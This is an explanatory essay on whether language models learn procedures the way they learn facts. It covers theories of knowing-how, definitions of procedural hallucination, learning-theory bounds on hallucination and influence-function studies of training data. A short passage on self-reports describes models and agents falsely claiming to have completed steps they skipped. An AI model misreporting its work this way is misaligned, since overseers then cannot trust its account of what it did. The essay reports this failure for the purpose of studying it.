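# Do language models learn procedures as well as facts, and are procedures as prone to confabulation?

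## What counts as a fact, a procedure and a confabulation

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and people ask them for both facts (the year a library opened) and procedures (how to cook lentils). *How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations ask for how-to advice. Models sometimes invent facts, a failure researchers have studied for years, mostly under the name of hallucination. It is less clear whether they invent steps as readily. The answer depends partly on whether they learn procedures in the same way as facts, and partly on what counts as a procedure and as an invention.

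### How training works

Developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, they feed the network a large body of text, much of it from the web, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. The training program then computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next, which is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for one in a hundred. To reduce the penalty, the program adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. It repeats this for trillions of tokens.

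A pretrained network continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers therefore train it further on example dialogues, and then usually with reinforcement learning, in which the network produces answers and the training program makes those that score well more likely. The scores may come from human raters, another model or an automatic check, such as running code.

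The pretraining penalty is calculated the same way for dates and instructions. The token after "the library opened in" and the token after "soak the lentils for" each add a term to the same sum, and errors on either change the same weights. Cyc, an older expert system, has a database of explicit statements that a program looks up when it needs them, whereas a neural network has only its weights. Budding (2025) points out in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that single weights do not generally correspond to single rules.

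### Knowing that and knowing how

Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) draws a distinction that seems to fit this subject well. Knowing that something is the case, such as that the Romans had a camp in a certain place, is different from knowing how to do something, such as prune trees. Ryle argued against the "intellectualist legend", the doctrine that acting intelligently means first consulting a proposition and then acting on it, so that a chef has to recite the recipe inwardly before cooking. The main objection is that this leads to a regress, because people can consult a proposition well or badly, and if doing it well required consulting another proposition, nobody could ever begin. Ryle also observed that people often perform well with no rule to cite, as when a witty person makes a joke but cannot give a recipe for it.

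Some philosophers still defend intellectualism. In Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson's version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How*, knowing how to do something is knowing, of some way of doing it, that it is a way to do it. One objection is that a learner may correctly believe an instructor who points at a swimmer and says "that is a way in which you could swim", and still be unable to swim. Intellectualists usually answer that the learner must grasp the way of swimming in a distinctively practical form. Carlotta Pavese models that form on a computer program, which breaks a task down into operations that the system can already execute. Critics find the idea of a practical form obscure, or suspect that it is just knowing how under another name.

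Psychologists draw a similar distinction between declarative memory, for facts and events, and procedural memory, for skills; Neal Cohen and Larry Squire appealed to Ryle's distinction in 1980. The standard case is the patient HM, who could form no new memories of facts or events after surgeons removed the hippocampus and neighbouring tissue to relieve epilepsy. Yet over ten trials HM became better at tracing a star seen only in a mirror. The case separates the two kinds of memory less cleanly than textbooks suggest, because HM needed the instructions again before each trial and so still relied on declarative information. Later research went beyond motor skills. *Structure and function of declarative and nondeclarative memory systems* (Squire and Zola, 1996) lists classification and artificial grammars among the things that people can learn nonconsciously.

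The psychologist John Anderson built the same division into ACT, a computational theory of cognition. *Acquisition of Cognitive Skill* (Anderson, 1982) represents facts as propositions in a network, and procedures as if-then rules called "productions". For example, if the goal is to add a column of digits and their sum is available, a production writes the sum below the column. A learner starts by interpreting facts about the task, and a process that Anderson called compilation turns those facts into productions that perform the task directly.

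The distinction between facts and procedures fits language models badly. A recipe is knowledge of how to do something, but a model takes it in and gives it back as sentences, which makes it declarative knowledge in Anderson's scheme, like a date. People learn from manuals too, but they can then practise, whereas a model that writes recipes cannot cook. Models do have abilities that look procedural in Anderson's sense, such as making a verb agree with its subject without quoting a rule. *Evaluating and Understanding Declarative and Procedural Knowledge in Language Models* (2026), a doctoral thesis from the University of Washington, defines "knowing that" as the recall and use of factual information and "knowing how" as the ability to perform tasks. By these definitions, a recipe recited from memory counts as factual knowledge, although it describes a skill. Ryle remarked that people can learn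 a truth suddenly but acquire a skill only gradually. That difference does not separate facts from procedures in a model, because it learns all content in pretraining through the same small adjustments of weights.

Budding proposes a notion of knowledge that does not depend on the human division. It comes from the philosopher Martin Davies, who placed tacit knowledge between behaving as a rule predicts, for whatever reason, and explicitly representing the rule and looking it up. On Davies's account, a system knows a rule tacitly when one internal mechanism is responsible for all the cases the rule covers. Suppose a network completes many differently worded prompts about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris". If a single component is responsible for all these answers, altering it will alter them all, but if the network has memorised each prompt separately, altering one answer will leave the others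 as they were.

Davies doubted that neural networks could meet this standard, because a word's internal pattern shifts with its context, so that "coffee" has a slightly different pattern in "drinking coffee" than in "a cup of coffee". Budding replies that language models place similar meanings close enough together in their internal representations to route them through a shared mechanism. The main evidence is an experiment by Kevin Meng and colleagues, who edited a model's weights so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in a different city, and found that the change carried over to reworded prompts. Budding calls this evidence preliminary, and it concerns a fact, but researchers could apply the same test to a model's ability to add. The contrast between one shared mechanism and a list of memorised cases applies on both sides of Ryle's distinction, and it may be more useful than his for explaining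 where models go wrong.

### Written procedures, executed procedures and self-reports

Chang and colleagues define a procedure as a sequence of actions directed at a goal, and they distinguish procedures that a model describes from procedures that something executes. A described procedure is a set of instructions for someone else to follow, such as "soak the lentils for eight hours, drain them, then steam them." The model cannot try the instructions out, so the reader discovers any mistake when following them.

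In an executed procedure the model carries out the steps itself, either in text or with tools such as a search engine. In one example from *When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (2026), the model starts with x = 5 and y = 8 and has to add them, multiply the result by y, divide by y, subtract y and multiply by y again. The steps give 13, 104, 13, 5 and 40.

A self-report is a model's account of how it reached an answer or of what it did. Self-reports need their own category because a report can be false even when the answer is right. The five steps of the arithmetic routine always reduce to x times y, so a model could reach 40 with a single multiplication and then claim to have worked through all five steps in order. For tasks done with tools, a log can show whether the model did what it reported. *Beyond Final Answers* (Badave, Borse and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI agents on industrial maintenance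 tasks, counts it as an error when an agent claims to have completed a step that its log does not contain.

### Confabulation and its neighbours

Confabulation is fluent, specific content that is false or unsupported and presented without any sign of doubt. The word comes from neurology and psychiatry, where it describes the false memories that some patients with amnesia relate in good faith, classically those with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder that often follows long-term heavy drinking. AI researchers more often say hallucination. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) traces that term to a Latin verb for wandering in the mind and to its psychiatric use for a perception with no external stimulus. An invented date has nothing to do with perception, so the memory disorder is the closer analogy, though it does not imply that a model believes its output.

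A model that answers "I don't know", or offers 1963 as a guess, is not confabulating. Not every bad set of instructions contains a confabulation either, as two examples from Chang and colleagues show. One model explained how to sell a share in a jointly owned apartment but left out the 30 days during which the co-owners may come forward to buy. The steps fail because of this omission, but the model invented nothing. Another model wrote a recipe for glazed nuts in a slow cooker without giving the cooking times or indicating when the lid should be on. The recipe is vague, and a confabulation needs specific content. If the recipe had called for a "candy setting", which no slow cooker has, the model would have confabulated.

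Calculation slips are harder to distinguish from confabulations. A model that says 8 × 13 is 114 is giving a specific, false and confident answer, which might meet the literal definition of confabulation. The two have different causes, though. A model that makes a slip has the numbers and the rule but misapplies the rule, whereas a model that confabulates fills a gap where it has no information. An observer who sees only the output often cannot tell which has happened.

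Chang and colleagues score written procedures for critical failures, which are errors serious enough to keep the reader from reaching the goal. These include omissions and severe vagueness as well as extraneous or contradictory steps, so the rate of critical failures does not measure how often a model confabulates.

### What researchers mean by "procedural hallucination"

Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly use "procedural hallucination" for something other than an invented step. Li and colleagues apply it to a response whose statements are all true but which the model reached by flawed reasoning or without support in its training data. Their formal definition leaves out flawed reasoning and requires that no single training example support the statement. Read literally, it would include a sound conclusion that a model had drawn by combining two documents.

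*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase to mean failing to report a value that the prompt determines. In the paper's opening example, a model counts the letter r in "strawberry", keeps a correct running tally through a long chain of working, and then gives a different final answer.

*DialFork* (Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase for a departure from a prescribed workflow. For example, when a user asks to book a viewing of a flat, the agent should ask which flat, but it starts a new property search and asks about the budget. An agent can depart from the workflow in this way without saying anything false. Badave and colleagues' related category covers skipped, reordered and fabricated steps, as well as the false claims of completion described above.

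In *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) say that a model hallucinates procedurally when it follows retrieved text that conflicts with a procedure it was told to apply. In their example, a model has instructions for vegan cooking and retrieves a classic tiramisu recipe from a search. If its answer includes the eggs and mascarpone, it has hallucinated procedurally, even though the recipe is accurate.

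No single phenomenon fits all of these definitions, because Li and colleagues require every statement to be true, while Karim and colleagues require the output to be wrong. If a model writes a lentil recipe from memory and makes up a step, the error may not fit any of them. The prompt contains no value to misreport, no workflow to depart from and no procedure to override, and Li and colleagues would class the false step as a factual hallucination instead. Published rates of "procedural hallucination" therefore don't measure how often models invent steps in the instructions they write.

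### An argument from the shared objective

The way models learn suggests a short argument that invented steps should be as common as invented facts:

1. One training objective produces both facts and procedures.
2. Confabulation comes from that objective.
3. So procedures are as prone to confabulation as facts.

Premise (1) holds for pretraining but less well for post-training, where developers can reward different kinds of content differently. For example, they can automatically test whether a program works, but not whether a recipe does. Premise (2) is at best incomplete because, as Li and colleagues note, factual hallucinations can emerge during fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) as well as during pretraining.

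Even if both premises were fully true, (3) would not follow. The same objective also teaches grammar, and according to Budding, there is fairly robust evidence that models represent grammatical rules. If training on the same objective produced the same error rate, models would get verb endings wrong about as often as obscure dates, and they don't. To reach (3), we would also have to assume that facts and procedures are equally hard to learn.

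Some content is arbitrary. A model has to memorise a stranger's birthday because it follows from nothing else in the training data. Other content is rule-determined, such as a sum, which follows from a pattern that a model can learn once and apply to new numbers. Procedures mix the two. In the recipe for glazed nuts, letting the nuts cool before bagging them follows from what generally happens with hot sugar, but fifteen minutes on high with the lid on is specific to that recipe.

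Whether procedures are as prone to confabulation as facts also depends on whether one counts individual statements or whole answers. Suppose a model invents 5% of the single facts people ask for and 2% of the steps it writes, each step independently of the others. It would then confabulate less often per statement when writing procedures, but about 18% of its ten-step procedures would contain at least one invented step, compared with 5% of its single-fact answers.

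## What learning theory predicts for arbitrary facts and for rules

Learning theory, the mathematical study of what a learner can infer from a given amount of data, gives good reason to doubt that facts and procedures are equally hard to learn. Adam Kalai, Santosh Vempala and their co-authors have used it to derive lower bounds on a pretrained model's error rate.

### Why a good predictor invents facts

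*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) divides individual facts into arbitrary ones and systematic ones, which follow from rules. For example, what someone named Alexa Wilkins ate last Tuesday, and where, is arbitrary because nobody could deduce it from other sentences. The fact that 572 is less than 120,523 is systematic because a model can learn the rule for comparing numbers.

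Kalai and Vempala's argument depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which she gives a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, they call a language model calibrated if the statements it produces with a given probability turn up, on average, about that often in real text. They count pieces of information rather than words, because people can word the same fact in many ways.

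An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing predicts how often real text will state facts that are missing from a model's training data. If we remove a random statement from the training data, the remaining data will lack it exactly when it appeared only once. The share of training statements that appear once therefore estimates the chance that the next statement will be new. If that share is 20%, about a fifth of future statements will be facts the model has not seen.

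A calibrated model has to assign at least roughly that fifth of its probability to statements outside its training data. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous. For example, Alexa Wilkins had only one of the many lunches she could have had. So nearly all of the fifth goes to falsehoods. Kalai and Vempala prove that the hallucination rate is at least the share of facts that appear once, minus the model's miscalibration and two corrections, which are small when the data set is large and false statements greatly outnumber true ones. They also construct a calibrated algorithm that hallucinates no more often than the share of facts that appear once, so proving a much higher lower bound would require further assumptions.

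The proof assumes error-free training data and at most one fact per document. It also assumes a kind of regularity, which in its simplest form means that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Facts about people with fixed habits violate this assumption, and Kalai and Vempala note that a model might hallucinate less about such people because it could learn the pattern. The bound depends heavily on the regularity assumptions. *Innovation* (2026) points out that without the assumption about probabilities, the bound becomes vacuous once the corpus is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements.

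Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on bigram models, which choose each item based only on the previous one. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films and varied how often the facts repeated. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. The hallucination rate could stay below that share without violating the bound because miscalibration also rose. When Miao and Kearns deliberately made models overconfident by giving some training examples extra weight, hallucination fell by up to 40%. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) repeated the bigram set-up and found only a modest and uneven drop, so the effect of repetition has firmer support than the effect of deliberate overconfidence.

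### From writing text to judging it

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend the analysis to errors of every kind. They compare writing text with a yes-or-no task, which is to look at a plausible text and decide whether it is valid. Let V be the set of valid texts and E the set of erroneous ones, with |V| and |E| for the number of texts in each. Half the items in the test are valid texts, in proportion to how often they occur in the training data, and half are random picks from E. Any language model can take this test. It accepts a text if it gives that text a probability above 1/|E|, and otherwise rejects it. The theorem is

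err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the probability that the model generates an error, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the share of test items that it misclassifies. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the texts it classifies as valid and those texts' share of the training distribution.

The proof has two cases. In the first, the model accepts some errors, say a tenth of them. Each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model generates those errors at least a tenth of the time. In the second, it rejects valid texts that make up a tenth of the training distribution. If it is calibrated, it must give about a tenth of its probability to rejected texts. Valid texts account for only a little of this, because there are |V| of them and each rejected one has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest falls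 on errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound, with a factor of 2 because each case concerns only half of the test.

Pretraining should keep δ small. If a model assigned too little total probability to the texts it accepts, scaling up their probabilities by a common factor would reduce the training penalty, and training makes such adjustments. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions fit this account, since the pretrained model was well calibrated and reinforcement learning made it less so. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) predicts that pretraining produces calibration over meanings when a model can predict which answers it is likely to give before it writes its first token. Reinforcement learning or step-by-step working can break that calibration. The bound therefore applies most directly to short answers from a base model, which has had only pretraining,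 and less surely to a chatbot that works through a calculation first.

A model can also avoid the bound by giving up calibration. For example, a model that always answers "I don't know" never errs. Kalai and colleagues use this point to reject the common view that hallucination is inevitable. They argue that hallucination persists after post-training because tests reward guessing, and they propose changing how those tests are scored.

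### The bound for arbitrary facts

To get a number out of the theorem, Kalai and colleagues imagine a world in which all facts are arbitrary. Every prompt, such as a question about someone's birthday, has one right answer. Chance picks it from a list of equally likely candidates, independently of the answers to all other prompts. The training data either gives the right answer or contains "I don't know". Then any method of learning satisfies, with a probability of at least 99%,

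err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The symbols have these meanings:

- err is the rate at which the base model gives wrong answers, on prompts that come up as often as they do in training.
- N is the number of training examples.
- sr is the singleton rate, the number of prompts that appear exactly once with an answer, divided by N.
- E_c is the set of wrong answers to prompt c, and min|E_c| is the size of the smallest such set. For birthdays it is 364.
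- δ is miscalibration, with the threshold for accepting an answer now at 1/min|E_c|.

The singleton rate is a share of training examples, not of people. Suppose a data set has ten statements about birthdays: six about Einstein's, two about Marie Curie's, and one each about two strangers'. Two of the ten statements are singletons, so the rate is 20%, even though half of the people appear only once.

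In a realistic data set with the same singleton rate and 100 million examples, the term for the number of wrong answers subtracts about 0.5 percentage points, and the term that depends on N subtracts about 1.5. A calibrated base model must then err at least 18% of the time. Kalai and colleagues show that some calibrated model errs about 20% of the time, so this floor is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can reach. This is the basis for their rule of thumb that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in the training data, a base model will hallucinate on at least about 20% of birthday facts. With only 10,000 examples, the term that depends on N would subtract more than 90 points, and the theorem would not guarantee any errors.

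The bound covers every learning method, so a better network design cannot remove it. Repeating a fact often enough in the training data can remove this particular cause of error. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) contrast birthdays with the capitals of countries, which all appear many times in training data and which models rarely get wrong.

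But models can get a fact wrong even when their training data repeats it. Kalai and Vempala expect most books and articles to appear several times in a large corpus, if only on their authors' web pages, yet models are notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a network may lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* (2026) develops a similar idea. It derives hallucination from limited memory in a closed world, where the model doesn't need to allow for unseen facts.

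Kalai and Vempala see "no statistical reason" why pretraining should cause hallucination about systematic facts. They compare making up a book title with writing 17 < 124398, supposing that neither has been written before. The title would be a fabrication, but the inequality is true. A model that has learned to compare numbers can correctly classify even unseen inequalities, so its error on the is-it-valid test, err_iiv, could be close to zero, and the theorem would then set no minimum error rate.

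The theory gives a minimum error rate for arbitrary facts but none for rules. This does not imply that models will get rules right, because a model can still fail to learn a rule for other reasons.

### How models get rules wrong

One reason is that the model may be unable to represent the rule. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with trigram models, which predict each word from the two before it. Such a model has to complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man with "his mind". Both gaps follow the words "out of", so the model must treat the sentences alike and will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. Counting letters poses a milder version of the problem, because language models receive words in chunks such as "D" and "EEP" rather than as letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many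 Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, it answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and found the single D.

This source of error matters most when a model carries out a procedure. A model may correctly describe how to count letters and then miscount, because describing the method and applying it require different abilities. The DeepSeek example also shows that writing out the steps can make a difficult rule manageable.

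Some rules are easy to state but require too much computation to apply. For example, a cipher can be broken by trying every key, but for a strong cipher no computer could finish the job. A model asked for the decrypted message can only decline or guess. Kalai and colleagues show that their theorem covers this case too, because a model that cannot decrypt a message also cannot recognise the right decryption. Most household instructions involve no such computation, but planning problems can, such as finding the best possible timetable for a large school.

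Unfamiliar prompts cause a different kind of error. Kalai and colleagues give the example of asking whether a pound of feathers or a pound of lead is heavier. Some models may get this wrong because the question differs from most of their training text. A comparable request for a procedure would be a standard recipe with an unusual restriction, such as baking bread without an oven. The model may include a step that the restriction rules out because the usual steps appear so often in its training text.

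Finally, models can reproduce mistakes in their training data. Many recipes include rinsing raw chicken, although food-safety agencies advise against it because splashing water spreads bacteria. A model that repeats this step has learned its data accurately. Unlike most errors, this kind becomes more likely the more often it appears in the data.

All these causes can also produce false facts, adding to the minimum error that the singleton rate sets for arbitrary facts. For rule-determined content, they account for all of the error. Better models and cleaner data can reduce the errors from most of these causes. Kalai and Vempala add that people often class mistakes on systematic facts as reasoning or arithmetic errors, not hallucinations. That would further widen the gap in counted hallucinations between the two kinds of content without making any answer more reliable.

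### Learning rules and facts in one network

These bounds cover facts and rules separately, but a language model has to learn both with the same weights. The flexibility it needs to store exceptions might prevent it from finding the rule. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies this problem in a setting simple enough to solve mathematically.

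Each training example in their model is a list of d random numbers with a label, either +1 or −1. For most examples, a hidden "teacher" rule sets the label by multiplying each number by a fixed weight, adding up the products and taking the sign of the total. For the remaining fraction, ε, a coin toss sets the label. These random labels stand for facts, since nothing else in the data determines them. The learner is trained on all the examples together, and nothing marks which labels come from the rule.

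Farné and colleagues measure two errors. The generalisation error is the share of new examples on which the learner disagrees with the teacher's rule. The memorisation error is the share of random labels in the training data that the learner fails to reproduce. The learner has to remember these random labels, which much of the earlier theory treated as noise that a good learner could ignore or at best tolerate.

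A linear learner, which has one weight for each of the d numbers, cannot both recall the coin tosses and apply the rule well. If it found the teacher's weights exactly, it would apply the rule perfectly but get about half of the coin tosses wrong. To recall more of them, it would have to move its weights away from the teacher's, which would also change its answers to new examples. Adjusting the regularisation, a penalty on large weights, shifts the balance between the two errors, but no setting makes both reasonably low.

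Spare capacity changes the result. Farné and colleagues analyse kernel methods, which behave like very wide networks whose inner layer stays fixed. A kernel method labels an input by a weighted vote among the training examples, and the strength of each vote depends on how similar that example is to the input. Write ρ for the similarity. With long lists of random numbers, two different examples have a ρ close to 0, while an example compared with itself has a ρ of about 1. Only the behaviour of the kernel near these two values matters, so two parameters, μ₁ and μ⋆, are enough to describe it. A simple kernel that can stand in for the whole class is

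K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²

For lists of 10,000 numbers, ρ between different examples is typically about 0.01. The term with μ₁ is then small, but thousands of these weak similarities add up to an estimate of the teacher's rule, so μ₁ governs rule learning. The term with μ⋆ contains ρ², which is only about 0.0001, so different examples hardly affect one another through it. That term reaches full strength when the input is itself a training example. The learner can therefore use it to correct its answer to one memorised example while leaving its other answers almost unchanged, which is why μ⋆ governs the storage of facts.

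Any kernel with μ⋆ above zero can recall every coin toss if the regularisation is close to zero. What this costs depends on the ratio of the two parameters. For learners that minimise squared error, recall comes free when

μ₁/μ⋆ = 1/√(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1)

At this ratio the learner remembers every fact and also reaches the lowest generalisation error possible for any kernel in the class. The ratio is about 1.03 when 10% of the labels are random and about 0.44 when half are, so more facts require relatively more storage. A learner with a higher ratio can learn the rule equally well, but only with regularisation that makes it lose some facts. With a lower ratio, it keeps the facts but learns the rule less well. The results are similar with the hinge loss, a different measure of training error, except that no kernel reaches both optima at once.

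Even the best kernel learns the rule more slowly than an ideal learner that only has to find the rule. In one setting with 10% facts, the kernel's generalisation error is 20.8% and the ideal learner's is 20.1%. The gap widens as the data grows. To halve an already small error, the squared-error kernel needs roughly four times as many examples, while the ideal learner needs only twice as many.

The theory concerns linear and kernel methods and does not cover language models. Farné and colleagues tried the task on image networks, using photographs in which cats and dogs had consistent labels and 1,228 cars had random ones. They trained each network, froze its inner layers and refitted the last layer with different amounts of regularisation. In a four-layer network, the version that did best on new cats and dogs still recalled the label of every car, while in a two-layer network the best version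 failed to recall some of the car labels.

The set-up also leaves out confabulation in the ordinary sense, because it tests recall only of facts in the training data and the learner cannot answer "I don't know". But it does show that one predictor, trained on one objective, can both learn a rule and store exceptions to it, using different parts of its internal representation for the two.

### What follows for written procedures

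Written procedures mix arbitrary and rule-determined content, as the recipe for glazed nuts did. Kalai and Vempala extend their bound to several types of fact, each with its own share of facts that appear once, and this extension is the natural one to apply to procedures. It predicts different error rates for different kinds of steps, since a menu name in an obscure program may appear once in the training data, while the boiling time for an egg appears thousands of times.

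Many values in procedures are also easier to get right than a birthday. Some have few plausible alternatives. If there are only four wrong answers, the bound for arbitrary facts subtracts 2/4, or 50 percentage points, and usually guarantees nothing. Others have more than one acceptable answer. Lentils, for example, will soften whether they soak for seven hours or nine. Some also follow a loose pattern, so a model that has read about many kinds of beans can make a fair guess about one it hasn't read about. Other values, such as legal waiting periods, have only one correct answer, and knowing the period for one kind of transaction may be little help with another.

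The number of arbitrary values in a text also matters. Suppose four of a text's ten steps each contain one, such as a time, a dose, a menu name or a legal waiting period, and the model gets each value wrong 5% of the time but makes no other mistakes. If the errors are independent, all four values are right with probability 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so about 19% of such texts would contain at least one wrong value. If each of the other six steps also had a 1% chance of error, about 23% of the texts would contain at least one error.

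Kalai and colleagues count a response with one or more falsehoods as a single error. To reach a 5% error rate on the text by that measure, the model could get each of the four values wrong no more than about 1.3% of the time.

The 19% figure assumes that the four errors are independent. If they always occurred together, 5% of texts would contain a wrong value, and if they never did, 20% would. Any other pattern of dependence gives a result between these limits, so independence is close to the worst case.

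Errors in a real text probably do cluster. The four values may come from the same web page, and then a model that never saw the page lacks all four. A model that confuses two versions of a program may give the wrong menu and then the wrong button. Suppose the model gets each value wrong 21% of the time on obscure subjects, which make up a fifth of requests, and 1% of the time on familiar ones. The average error rate is still 5% per value, but now about 15% of the texts contain an error. That share is 61% for obscure subjects and 4% for familiar ones.

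The theory does not determine how strongly errors cluster. Kalai and colleagues assume that the right answers to different prompts are independent, but this assumption is about the world, not about a model's mistakes within one text. Kalai and Vempala allow only one fact per document and acknowledge that having several might make a model less likely to hallucinate. Neither team measured the correlation between errors.

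Because errors cluster, someone following the instructions who finds one wrong value should raise their estimate of the chance that each of the others is wrong. In the example with obscure and familiar subjects, that chance rises from 5% to about 18%. Errors can also spread to steps that involve no arbitrary content. If the model invents the dose and then correctly multiplies it by the number of days, the total is still wrong.

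## Tracing answers back to the documents a model was trained on

In theory, a model has to memorise arbitrary facts but can use a general pattern to work out content that follows rules. If real models learn this way, a correct date should depend heavily on the few training documents that give it, while a correct sum should depend a little on each of many documents that show how to do sums. Researchers can check this by estimating which documents made a given answer more likely.

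### How influence functions work

The obvious method is to remove a document, train the model again and see whether the answer becomes less likely. Nobody can afford to do this for millions of documents, so researchers use influence functions, which estimate the effect from the finished model. They calculate how fast the log-probability of an answer would change if document x counted slightly more in training:

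influence of x = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ)

The symbols have these meanings:

- θ is the full set of the model's weights.
- L(x, θ) is the training penalty on document x. Its gradient, ∇L, lists how much the penalty would rise for a small increase in each weight. Training moves the weights the other way, hence the minus sign.
- H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the penalty on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse, H⁻¹, shrinks any movement that would make the model much worse on other documents.
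- f(θ) is the log-probability of the answer, and ∇f lists how much it would rise for a small increase in each weight.

Suppose a model had only one weight, with ∇L = −2, H = 4 and ∇f = 3. Giving the document more importance would raise the weight at a rate of 2/4 = 0.5. The log-probability of the answer would then rise at a rate of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, which is the document's influence. If the curvature H were 40 instead of 4, the other documents would hold the weight in place more firmly, and the influence would be only 0.15.

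For a model with 7 billion weights, the full Hessian would have 49 quintillion entries. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) therefore approximates it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which Roger Grosse and colleagues had adapted to large language models. EK-FAC treats the network's layers as independent, so each layer has its own smaller Hessian. It then replaces each layer's Hessian with two much smaller matrices, one for how the layer's inputs vary together and one for how the gradients at its outputs vary together, and rescales the result to fit the gradients better. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two matrices have two million entries in total, compared with a trillion in the layer's Hessian.

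The formula assumes that training has reached a minimum of the penalty, but developers usually stop earlier. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists this mismatch among several theoretical reasons to doubt the estimates. In practice, the estimates are still somewhat informative. Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then repeated the training without the 2,000 that EK-FAC ranked as most influential. Accuracy was 38%, compared with 57% when they left out 2,000 at random. They could not run the same check for pretraining because it would have taken too much computation.

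### Comparing facts with mathematics

Ruis and colleagues studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, pretrained on the same data. Ranking all the data for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining itself, so they sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, spread evenly over training.

Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as what year the Beinecke Library opened, and 40 reasoning questions. Both models had the same 20 reasoning questions about the slope of a line through two points. The other 20 were two-step arithmetic problems, such as (7 − 4) × 7, for the smaller model and linear equations, such as 5x + 21 = 91, for the larger one. Both models wrote out their working, and the influence scores cover the working as well as the final answer.

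A document that helped a model find the slope between one pair of points usually helped with other pairs. For the smaller model, the average correlation between documents' scores for two slope questions was 0.32, compared with 0.06 for two factual questions. For the larger model, the factual average was 0.03, and the correlation for some pairs of slope questions reached 0.96.

Individual documents also usually had less influence on reasoning answers than on factual ones, especially in the larger model. For this comparison, Ruis and colleagues divided each influence score by the answer's information content (the negative logarithm of its probability) to make long and short answers comparable. Influence varied more across factual questions than across reasoning questions, as one would expect if each fact depends on a few documents that a sample may or may not include.

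They then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question, the top 0.01%, for its answer. For the smaller model, they found the answers to 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the reasoning questions. For the larger model, which was asked more obscure factual questions, the figures were 30% and 0%.

Many of the top documents for slope questions instead showed how to calculate a slope. One was a JavaScript function that subtracts one y-coordinate from the other and divides by the difference in x. Another was a multiple-choice question about the formula. Documents like these were in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. A worksheet on the order of arithmetic operations was in the top ten for 11 of the 20 arithmetic problems. By contrast, a pest-control page helped the larger model answer that a housefly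 larva is called a maggot, but it was not in the top ten for any other question.

Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models answer reasoning questions by combining procedural knowledge from documents that contain similar reasoning, rather than by retrieving the answers. *Generalization v.s. Memorization* (2024) found a similar pattern with a different method. It counted how often related phrases from questions and answers occurred together in the training data of the Pythia models. Memorisation was strongest for factual questions and grew with model size only for those questions, while larger models produced more novel output in translation and reasoning.

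### Shared procedures or shared wording

Questions about slopes share vocabulary and layout as well as a procedure. To separate the effect of the procedure from that of the wording and layout, Ruis and colleagues wrote control questions that needed no reasoning, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" The scores for this question had an average correlation of only 0.05 with those for slope questions that did need reasoning.

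The controls supported the procedural explanation more for slope questions than for linear equations. For the larger model, 138 of the 190 pairs of slope questions had a higher correlation than any slope question had with a question of another kind. Only 34 of the 190 pairs of linear equations passed the same test, and Ruis and colleagues attribute most of the correlation between equations to superficial similarities.

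Layout also affected the slope results. Two answers that differed only in their numbers had a correlation of 0.89, while two that used the same formula but different line breaks had a correlation of 0.55. The controls do not fully remove this problem. They resemble the real questions, but their answers lack the long, nearly identical working.

Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, give more reason for concern. They put the same questions into different answer formats and compared the gradients. Gradient similarity was about 0.4, after correction for noise, for different tasks in similar formats, and about zero for the same task in dissimilar formats. They compared fine-tuning examples without using a Hessian, so their result does not directly refute the one for pretraining documents.

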